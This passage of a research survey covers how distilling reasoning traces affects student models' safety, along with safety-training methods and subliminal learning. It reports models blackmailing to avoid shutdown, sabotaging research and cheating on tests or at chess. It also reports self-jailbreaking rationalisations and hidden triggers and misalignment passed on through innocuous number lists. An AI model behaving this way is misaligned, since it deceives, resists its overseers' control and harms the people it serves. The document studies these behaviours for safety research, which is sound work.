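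The small rise in toxicity mostly disappears when the chat average excludes a 4-billion-parameter model that has no matching R1 student. The chat average is then 20.0%, almost the same as the students' 20.3%. But individual students changed a lot. Toxicity fell from 32.6% to 15.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and rose from 8.1% to 19.7% for the Llama student. When the instructions demanded offensive text, the Llama student's toxicity was 50.1%, compared with 8.1% for the chat model.

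Nearly all of the rise in stereotyping under neutral instructions comes from the smallest student, which had a stereotyping rate of 39%, compared with 16% for its chat counterpart. The other three students were within one percentage point of their chat counterparts. All four did worse when told to ignore content rules. But when the instructions also expressed hatred of a particular group, the Llama student's rate was lower than the chat model's, at 22% compared with 79%.

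The s1.1 models look worst on most measures, but some of their refusals may be failures to answer in the required form. The smallest one refused every harmless ethics question when its prompt contained no examples, but refused none when the prompt contained five. It also learned from far less data than DeepSeek's students, whose training on general tasks may have helped them retain the ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

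### What were the students like before distillation?

These comparisons don't show how much safety distillation removed. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the models used to build the students, and only the largest, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was a finished chat model. The others were base models, which hadn't had the training that teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. A student built from a base model may therefore be less safe than a chat model of the same size because it never had that training, not because the traces undid it.

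In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six students in Chinese and again compared them with chat models. The models had to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions in one test, and were asked risky questions directly in another.

| Student | Risks identified, chat model (%) | Risks identified, student (%) | Harmful answers, chat model (%) | Harmful answers, student (%) |
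|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 51.5 | 54.4 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 70.0 | 66.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 69.2 | 76.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, 14B | 91.6 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen, 32B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama, 70B | 87.4 | 82.6 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

Four of the six students were worse at identifying risks, and all six were worse at identifying discrimination. But four of the six gave fewer harmful answers, and average refusal rates were nearly the same (59.4% for the students and 60.7% for the chat models).

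The 70-billion-parameter student is the only model in the table with a true before-and-after comparison. Its accuracy on discrimination fell from 76.5% to 62.2%, but it refused slightly more risky questions than before and gave half as many harmful answers. So DeepSeek's training set made this model worse at recognizing a problem without making it more harmful, at least in Chinese.

The results were far worse in English. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 clearly harmful requests to a range of reasoning models. These models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. Both this experiment and the Chinese one tested DeepSeek's student models, so the choice of test must explain much of the difference. Yong and Bach also used a strict threshold of 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, which can count mildly harmful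 answers.

The results for s1.1-7B are especially useful because it started as a finished chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on about 1,000 science and puzzle traces, it often produced reasoning that justified complying with harmful requests. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, for example, a model might assume that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defenses. Across the models, between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning of this kind.

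The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same requests as safe or unsafe, they chose "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The researchers also searched the s1.1 training data for common excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. The student probably learned a general habit of looking for a way to solve the problem, then applied it to requests it should have refused. This is an inference, since a phrase search can miss similar reasoning in other words.

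### A student with its teacher's skill but not its restraint

A student's explanations can become more harmful even as its answers improve. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a question about groups of people requires recognizing a difference between them. For instance, a Catholic diocese may favor Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer.

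The teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, received the correct label for each of 4,800 questions and wrote a trace of two to four sentences to explain it. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on these traces, its accuracy on 1,624 test questions rose from 39.0% to 68.2%. But on 435 of those questions (26.8%), its explanation was more harmful than the one it had given before training. The teacher's own explanations had similar problems on only 2.0% of questions. In the paper's example, the student correctly accepts the diocese's preference but adds that Catholics have "superior moral understanding".

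The student seems to have learned to discuss group differences without learning where the teacher would stop. However, the 26.8% counts only explanations that got worse, so it isn't a net change. The original model also failed to give a usable answer to about a quarter of the questions, and a refusal is unlikely to contain a harmful explanation. In 275 of the 435 cases, training worsened an existing problem. The median toxicity score rose by 7.1%, but only from 0.000038 to 0.000041 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the flagged explanations failed to point out a harmful assumption, an omission that a toxicity classifier can easily miss.

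Pan and colleagues had the teacher write safer explanations for the flagged cases and trained the student again. This reduced the number of cases to 119 without lowering accuracy. They appear to have counted the cases on the same questions they used to retrain the student, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. Asking the teacher for safer traces from the start left 182 cases but lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.6% on questions that call for equal treatment.

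### Three possible causes

A student could become less safe because its teacher was unsafe, because the traces contained no examples of safe behavior, or because further training of any kind can weaken what a model learned before. More than one of these causes could apply to the same student.

DeepSeek found that without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe responses more than 20% of the time, compared with around 15% for the chat model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This matters because students can copy a teacher's faults. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation passes on a teacher's mistakes disproportionately, though the paper didn't study reasoning traces.

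But students can be less safe than their teachers. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions and gave no harmful answers, a better result than any of its six students on the same benchmark. The gap between teacher and student in DART also suggests that the teacher wasn't the main source of the student's problems, since few of the teacher's traces had them.

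A student can become less safe even when no teacher model wrote its training data. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on GSM8K, whose solutions were written by people. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response rose by about five percentage points on average. An unsafe teacher may increase this effect. To measure the teacher's contribution, researchers could train copies of a student on the same problems, using traces from a safe version of a teacher for one copy and an unsafe version for another. Checking the traces for unsafe content wouldn't be enough, because a teacher's traits can pass to a student through data that shows no sign of them, which is called subliminal learning.

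**Mathematics traces never show the student how to decline a request.** When Yong and Bach added as few as 50 safety examples to the s1.1 data, the student refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. A small addition can therefore prevent the damage, but the lack of such examples may not have caused it, because safety examples might restore refusal whatever had weakened it. Adding 50 ordinary conversations to another copy of the data instead would at least show whether the content of the examples mattered.

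Distillation can weaken refusal even when the training data has nothing to do with mathematics. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes three students that became less safe on most tests after learning from harmless instructions. In one of them, a Gemma model, harmful compliance on the SORRY-Bench test rose by 35.32% when the training text used the standard chat format and by only 3.14% when it didn't, so part of the damage depended on the data's format. The other format also produced smaller gains in ability, so it may have protected the student partly by teaching it less.

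Yan and colleagues tested this cause more directly. They kept the context of the mathematics problems but replaced the reasoning with a task that only required copying earlier text. Training on the copying task lowered the rate of harmful responses by 0.05 points, while training on the reasoning data raised it by 5.27 points. Training on text about mathematics therefore wasn't enough by itself to weaken safety. But copying is easy, so it may have changed the student's weights much less than the reasoning data did. A fairer control would use a non-reasoning task that changes the weights by a similar amount.

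Such controls can fail in other ways. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to refuse harmless questions instead of answering them. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so the result couldn't show whether the researchers' explanation was right. The set of answers also contained 1,000 different texts, while the sets of refusals contained only 1 or 154. A test of the three causes should therefore include both harmless and harmful requests, and use training sets with similar variety.

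### What a check on the final answer misses

Because rejection sampling ignores the reasoning, it could let unsafe habits through along with useful ones.

Yan and colleagues provide evidence for this from deliberately altered traces. They had GPT-4o-mini edit longer GSM8K traces to include lazy habits, such as confirming a first guess without rethinking it, relying on familiar shortcuts, or following only part of an instruction. In a control set, GPT-4o-mini removed those habits. Traces in the two sets were similar in length, and Yan and colleagues say the habits caused no wrong answers and added no harmful content.

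Training on the lazy traces raised the rate of harmful responses in all eight models, by an average of 14.9 points. The control traces raised it by an average of 1.8 points, though it fell in five models. The effect varied widely between models. OLMo2-1B's rate rose by only 0.3 points with the lazy traces, less than with the control traces, while Mixtral-8x7B's rose by 29.2 points even with the control traces. Still, a filter that checks only final answers would not reject the lazy traces, which did more damage on average. The experiment doesn't show how common these habits are in unedited teacher traces.

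In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) filtered cheating out of a model's training data. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one. It cheated this way 28% of the time. Using a language model as a judge and then checking by hand, they kept only the honest solutions, removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts, and trained GPT-4o-mini on the result.

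After training on honest solutions, the model cheated more than it had before, even on new problems of the same kind. This was probably because the solutions still came with reasoning about cheating. In one trace, the model generating the solution notices that the test for a minimum function expects 20 when the right answer is 0. It considers adding a special case to pass the test, then decides to implement the correct logic first. About half of the traces mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them.

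GPT-4o-mini cheated less after it was trained on honest solutions with the prompt unchanged. Other OpenAI models were also trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, and every one cheated more after training on the set with the altered prompts than after ordinary training, so the effect probably doesn't depend entirely on hidden similarities between a model and its own writing. The results show that a perfect check on outcomes can leave a bad habit in the training data, at least in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

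Ordinary mathematics and coding traces may pass on unsafe habits in the same way, but neither experiment tests that directly. Azarbal and colleagues deliberately prompted the model to think about cheating, and they don't believe their method explains why the strongest models cheat. A more realistic test would build training sets from a teacher's normal traces that reach right answers, then remove traces with bad reasoning habits from half of the sets. If students trained on the filtered sets refused more harmful requests and cheated less than the others, while still answering harmless requests, the habits would be at least part of the cause of the unsafe behavior.

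## Which traces teach a student to behave safely?

When Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to a set of science and puzzle traces, their student refused nearly all harmful requests. Other researchers have compared different kinds of safety examples and found that traces work well when they recognize a danger and refuse without wavering, even if they are short. Training a model to explain why an action is right can also improve its conduct in situations unlike its training data, but it doesn't always do so.

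### Reasoning from a written policy

The simplest safety example pairs a harmful request with a short apology. A student trained on these bare refusals has to infer the rule from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this wastes data and teaches the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests poorly. For its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI instead used traces that apply a written policy:

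1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model a request along with the policy for that kind of request. The model writes a trace that cites the policy, then an answer.
3. A scoring model that can also see the policy rates the examples, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text.

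After the last step, the trace still refers to the policy, but the prompt no longer contains it. To predict the trace, the model has to learn what the policy contains and when it applies. OpenAI then continues with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model to set rewards.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The user has disguised the question with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In the trace, the model decodes the question, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, checks this against the policy on illicit behavior, and refuses.

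In mathematics, students did much worse after training on traces written by a teacher that could see the solution. Hiding the policy from the student probably does less harm because the same policy applies to thousands of requests, so the student can memorize it. Each mathematics problem has its own solution, which the student can't know in advance.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models at balancing answers to harmless requests against resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reinforcement learning stage to penalize unsafe answers according to their severity and reward helpfulness within the policy, instead of rewarding correct refusals.

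### Bare refusals, short traces and long traces

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared several kinds of safety example on the same students. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected different responses to the resulting prompts, and used a classifier to discard unsafe responses. Each training set had 1,000 of the remaining examples, plus 100 harmless requests with answers from DeepSeek-R1.

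The students were three of DeepSeek's R1 students and Qwen3-14B. The researchers tested them on 50 harmful questions, asked directly and with two kinds of jailbreak, and on 150 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table averages their results. The last column covers MATH500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

| Safety examples | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Mathematics and coding (%) |
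|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| R1, ordinary prompt | 40.8 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1, told to consider safety | 11.5 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| R1, told to assess risks and refuse at once | 5.7 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, short traces | 6.8 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o, template traces | 4.2 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Bare refusals | 31.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

In the template traces, GPT-4o checks the request against eight fixed categories of harm. These traces and the short ones worked about as well as the best long traces from R1. With only 50 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The experiment shows that short traces can be enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the teacher changed too.

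Training on bare refusals had very different effects across students, which the average obscures. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time both before and after training. Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 60.0% to 1.3%, the lowest of any training set, but its LiveCodeBench score also fell, from 63.9% to 25.9%. The 32-billion-parameter student lost 40 points on MATH500. Each bare refusal contained an empty trace, so these students may have learned to skip reasoning on ordinary problems too.

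Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in *ThinkSafe*. Training on bare refusals made Qwen3 students refuse many harmless requests, especially the smallest students. The share of harmless requests refused rose from 5.2% to 83.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter student, from 1.2% to 61.6% for the 1.7-billion one, and from 0.8% to 32.0% for the 4-billion one. Zhang, Loye and colleagues may have avoided this by including harmless requests in their training data, taken from the same collection as their test questions.

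### Safe answers with wavering reasoning

Training on R1's ordinary traces did little to make the student safer, even though the classifier had approved the reasoning and the answers. To find out why, Zhang, Loye and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to search the traces for risky patterns. In some, R1 missed the danger. In others, it gave harmful details while reasoning, or refused in its reasoning but complied in the answer. The classifier removed most of these traces.

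Filtering missed a pattern the researchers call weak vacillation, in which the trace rejects the harmful request but goes back and forth on the story around it. For example, if a jailbreak asks the model to play a criminal who explains how to make a bomb, the trace rules out the bomb instructions but leaves open whether to play the criminal. The share of traces with this pattern rose from 33% to 66% after filtering because so many of the other traces were removed.

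The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on sets of 250 examples. When the classifier chose the examples, attacks succeeded 45% of the time. Removing every risky habit except weak vacillation did not lower that rate, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it to 21%. Only 6.6% of R1's original responses had none of the habits, so telling the teacher to refuse firmly takes less work than filtering its traces afterward.

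The wavering traces are the safety equivalent of mathematics traces that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They also suggest that doubt is not always useful. It can help a student leave a wrong approach in mathematics, but once a trace has correctly recognized a request as harmful, further doubt can only move the student toward complying. Doubt is more useful when a harmless request sounds dangerous. Students trained on firm refusals rejected 7.5% of such requests, compared with 1.9% for those trained on R1's ordinary traces.

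Lee, Park and colleagues found a similar weakness in the safety data from *SafeChain* (2025), which a larger teacher had written. After the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained on this data, its rate of harmful answers on StrongReject, a set of forbidden questions, rose from 8.3% to 41.2%. *SafeChain* reports that long reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model safer. In one of its tests, only 32.3% of responses from DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student were safe.

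### Safety reasoning in the student's own words

Lee, Park and colleagues train the student on its own traces instead of an outside teacher's. In their method, ThinkSafe, they tell the student that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. The student writes a trace and an answer, a classifier removes unsafe responses, and the researchers delete the instruction before training. For harmless requests, the student answers normally. The method relies on the student's ability to recognize harm when prompted. Yong and Bach found that reasoning models keep this ability even when they comply with harmful requests.

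The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three tests, and the reasoning score covers mathematics and science. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 traces that a larger teacher wrote using a safety policy.

| Safety examples | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| Bare refusals | 26.7 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
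| SafeChain | 49.6 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 30.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| Student's own traces (ThinkSafe) | 22.5 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

The paper explains the advantage with KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let p be the student's probabilities for its responses to a request, α the share of those responses that are safe, and p⁺ the student's probabilities after the unsafe responses have been filtered out. For any target r that contains only safe responses,

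KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the divergence that any safe target must have. The second is zero only if r matches the student's own filtered responses. Suppose a student complies with a request 80% of the time, gives refusal A 15% of the time and gives refusal B 5% of the time. Filtering out the compliant responses leaves 75% A and 25% B, which has a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61, from the student's original distribution. A teacher that always writes B is no safer, but its divergence is ln 20, or 3.00.

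This argument concerns how much the student has to change, not how safe it becomes. Telling the student to refuse also shifts its wording, so ThinkSafe doesn't quite keep that change to a minimum. The refusal instruction may contribute as much to ThinkSafe's advantage over SafeChain, which uses the same requests, as the student's own wording does. Zhang, Loye and colleagues also greatly improved R1's traces by telling it to consider safety. But Lee, Park and colleagues report that students lost reasoning ability even when trained on traces from other models of similar size, so teacher and student can be mismatched even when the teacher isn't much larger.

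### A safe teacher doesn't guarantee a safe student

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested policy-based traces across 42 teacher-student pairs. The seven teachers were QwQ-32B and the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The six students were ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each teacher saw the relevant policy when it wrote its traces. A classifier then removed unsafe traces, and the researchers deleted the policy before fine-tuning the students.

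Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but they didn't always produce safer students. A student's safety depended on the particular pairing of teacher and student, sometimes even when both came from the same base model. The safety gap between teachers and students remained after reinforcement learning.

Learning from the weak 1.5-billion-parameter teacher damaged the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's general ability. Its performance on GSM8K and general-knowledge questions fell by 48% to 57%. The classifier checked only whether a trace was safe, so it could let through poor reasoning that the student then copied.

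Policy-based traces still made students harder to attack. The success rate of an automated jailbreak that revises its prompts after each failure fell from 68% to 18% against Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% against Llama-3.2-1B. The students also had different teachers, so their size may not explain the gap.

The student's safety also varied between attempts at the same request. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first received an unsafe response received safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe responses were closer to what the student would have predicted before training, which suggests that it kept some of its old behavior despite adopting the new reasoning style. The measure may also partly reflect the difference between refusing and answering, since a refusal in the new style will differ from the old model's writing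 regardless of what caused the refusal.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose the safest of the eight responses. They chose the one for which the student's internal values at the end of the response were least like those of its untrained version. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests. Performance also fell by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal loss" described in the paper's abstract.

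A teacher can be smaller than its student. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to transfer safe behavior from SafeLM-1.7B, which learned it during pretraining, to Llama-3.2-3B. The teacher gives feedback on the student's own responses, including unsafe ones that a fixed set of good traces would leave out. Separate training on ordinary instructions preserves the student's general ability.

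### Teaching Claude why

Besides refusal, safe behavior includes how an AI agent acts when its instructions, its own goals and other people's interests conflict. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced harmful choices in such cases, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test scenarios gave the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

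The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well. This reduced its average misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be transparent, and deleted those instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations.

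| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good actions in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning | 29 | about 3% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

The advice examples were much less like the test. In them, a user faced the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model only discussed what the user should do. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Training on the advice barely helped without that rewriting, so the quality of the reasons seems to matter as well as their presence.

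Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice showed the least misbehavior on the audits' overall measure. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can make it less useful for detecting a problem without fixing the problem.

"Reasoning" here means the explanation the user sees. The researchers switched off Claude's extended thinking, so these results don't show that adding ethical arguments to a hidden trace would work equally well. The instructions may also have changed the responses in other ways. Repeating some of the experiments with 8,000 examples in every set gave similar results, which rules out the number of examples as the cause. Researchers could measure how much the reasons themselves contributed by deleting them from the best responses and training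 another copy on what was left.

The prompt used in training mattered too. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on good responses reduced misbehavior more when the prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Azarbal and colleagues found that their student cheated more when they deleted the instruction to cheat from its training prompts. Both results make sense if a student learns from how a response differs from what its prompt would normally produce.

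### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on text without conversations. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well and explain their decisions. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

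The improvement survived reinforcement learning in a Haiku-class model, but the researchers used only environments that target harmlessness. They also say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from midtraining, which is training on documents between pretraining and the final stages. Documents about misaligned AIs made OpenAI's model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic tests with chats and agents, documents about well-behaved AIs produced about the same results as documents about badly behaved ones. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't directly contradict each other.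 Anthropic got its best results by combining documents with carefully written conversations, and the conversations may have taught the model to act on what it had read.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, safe written reasoning may be a less reliable sign of how a model will act.

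### How the same properties work in mathematics and safety

Shortening a trace usually makes a student worse at mathematics, and Lù and Reddy found that cutting a web agent's reasoning short was worse than removing it. Short safety traces do better, probably because recognizing a plainly harmful request takes only a step or two and because the teacher wrote them as complete arguments. That may not hold for disguised requests like the ROT13 example, which a model has to decode first, or for longer dilemmas, which may require it to weigh several options. Neither *ThinkSafe* nor Zhang, Loye and colleagues' main comparison varies trace length while keeping the teacher and arguments fixed.

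Correctness is harder to compare between mathematics and safety. Student models trained on mathematics learn nearly as much from many traces with wrong answers as from correct ones, because most of the reasoning is still useful. The safety experiments filter out unsafe answers before training, so they don't show whether a careful safety argument followed by a harmful answer would teach caution or compliance. The wavering traces fit the behavioral hypothesis, that a student mainly learns ways of reasoning, because the student learned to hesitate even though every trace ended safely.

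Giving reasons helps in both mathematics and safety. A student needs the written steps to calculate an answer in mathematics, but the reasons in a refusal may either teach the rule or simply prompt the student to check for danger before answering. Training on swapped traces, which pair each refusal with reasons for refusing a different harmful request, could distinguish between these two explanations. The success of the template traces suggests that a routine check may account for much of the benefit when requests are plainly harmful.

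## Can a trait pass through traces that show no sign of it?

A student can acquire a teacher's trait from text in which neither people nor language models can detect it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, so choosing a teacher from another model family usually prevents it. But the traces that suit a student best may come from a teacher in its own family.

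### A preference hidden in numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher is an ordinary model with a line such as "You love owls" in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The researchers ask it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the list begins 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, and the teacher adds 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A program discards any answer that isn't only numbers in the requested format. The researchers then take a fresh copy of the same model, without the line about owls, fine-tune it on the remaining lists, and ask for its favorite animal.

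In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher told to love wolves. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on 10,000 lists. The second figure is for the best of several LoRA settings, with the model's default system prompt. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

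The effect also occurs with other kinds of text and more serious traits. When Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers, code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, the students inherited the misalignment, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). However, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as it should have if the numbers hinted at owls in a way that any model could pick up.

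### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from their teacher's original weights. Suppose that training has changed the teacher slightly, and the student takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs. To first order (ignoring terms that become negligible for very small changes), that step can't move the student against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. With squared error as the imitation loss, the derivation has four steps:

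1. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ.
2. The student still has the original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by that same amount. Its loss is ½‖JΔ‖².
3. One step of gradient descent with a small step size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ.
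4. The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way. It is Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative because it is a square times a positive number.

If the teacher changed through a gradient step on a loss of its own, the student's step can't raise that loss, to first order. The same argument applies to the usual training loss on text, but only on average over the tokens the teacher might write.

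In an invented example with two weights, training has raised the teacher's first weight by 0.1 and its second by 0.2. On an unrelated input, the model's output is (3 × first weight) − second weight, so the teacher's output has risen by 0.1. To imitate it, the student changes its weights in the proportions 0.3 and −0.1. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's and teacher's changes is still positive, at 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01.

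Now suppose the student started from different weights, which make its output 0.5 higher than the teacher's. It has to lower its output, so it changes its weights in the proportions −1.5 and 0.5. The product is −1.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05. The student moved against the teacher's change because the gap between their starting points was larger than that change.

### From one step to thousands

Under the theorem, transfer can be zero. If the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the chosen inputs, JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing from it. The theorem also assumes a small change to the teacher's weights and a single training step for the student, but real students take hundreds or thousands of steps. In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights don't change, only its system prompt.

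In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyzed training over many steps. The gradients at the student's current weights no longer match those from the teacher's training, and the teacher's change combines the effects of many examples, so only part of the student's update keeps the form that can't be negative.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measured this in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The teacher learned from labeled digits and had three extra outputs that its training ignored. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, it recognized 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

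The student's imitation updates also slightly favored digit recognition on 78% of steps. Their average cosine similarity with the direction that improves recognition was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Repeated throughout training, this slight bias was enough to teach the task. When the researchers removed the component in that direction from the updates, the student imitated the extra outputs just as well but recognized only 10.1% of digits.

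Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that a student in a similar experiment did better as its teacher moved away from their shared starting weights, then worse once the teacher had moved too far. In a narrower test, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and the student imitated only the teacher's answers about digits. A small, simple network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, passed on almost none. So sharing starting weights isn't enough if the trait barely affects the outputs that the student imitates.

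### What in the text carries the trait

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect in language models to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a teacher told to love cats might continue a list with 7 where one told to love owls would write 3. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training loss.

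Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* how a student picks up a preference from such tokens. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behavior in one direction when added to the model's internal values. The instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. As the student learns to write those numbers, it learns a similar vector, which gives it the preference. Undoing the shift along that vector removed more than half of the student's preference.

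This account also helps explain which traits pass and why they rarely pass between model families. Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for 16 animals. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to the model never made it name those animals, and students didn't acquire those preferences from number lists either. A different model represents cats by a different vector, so the quirks in a teacher's numbers don't lead it to the same preference.

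### Skills, triggers and cheating

A favorite animal is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits harder to produce. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, and removed anything related to letters or spelling. Training on the remaining answers raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. The student reached 59.8% when LoRA changed only the attention layers of both teacher and student.

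The best single steering vector reached only 48.8%. It got no answers right for counts above ten, which the teacher's training did not include, while the stronger student got 11.1% right. A single vector may therefore explain preferences better than skills.

The researchers then trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and trained students on its number lists. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name and to none of the others. In a third experiment, training on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess raised the student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9% to 58.3%. Control students trained on other models' lists cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

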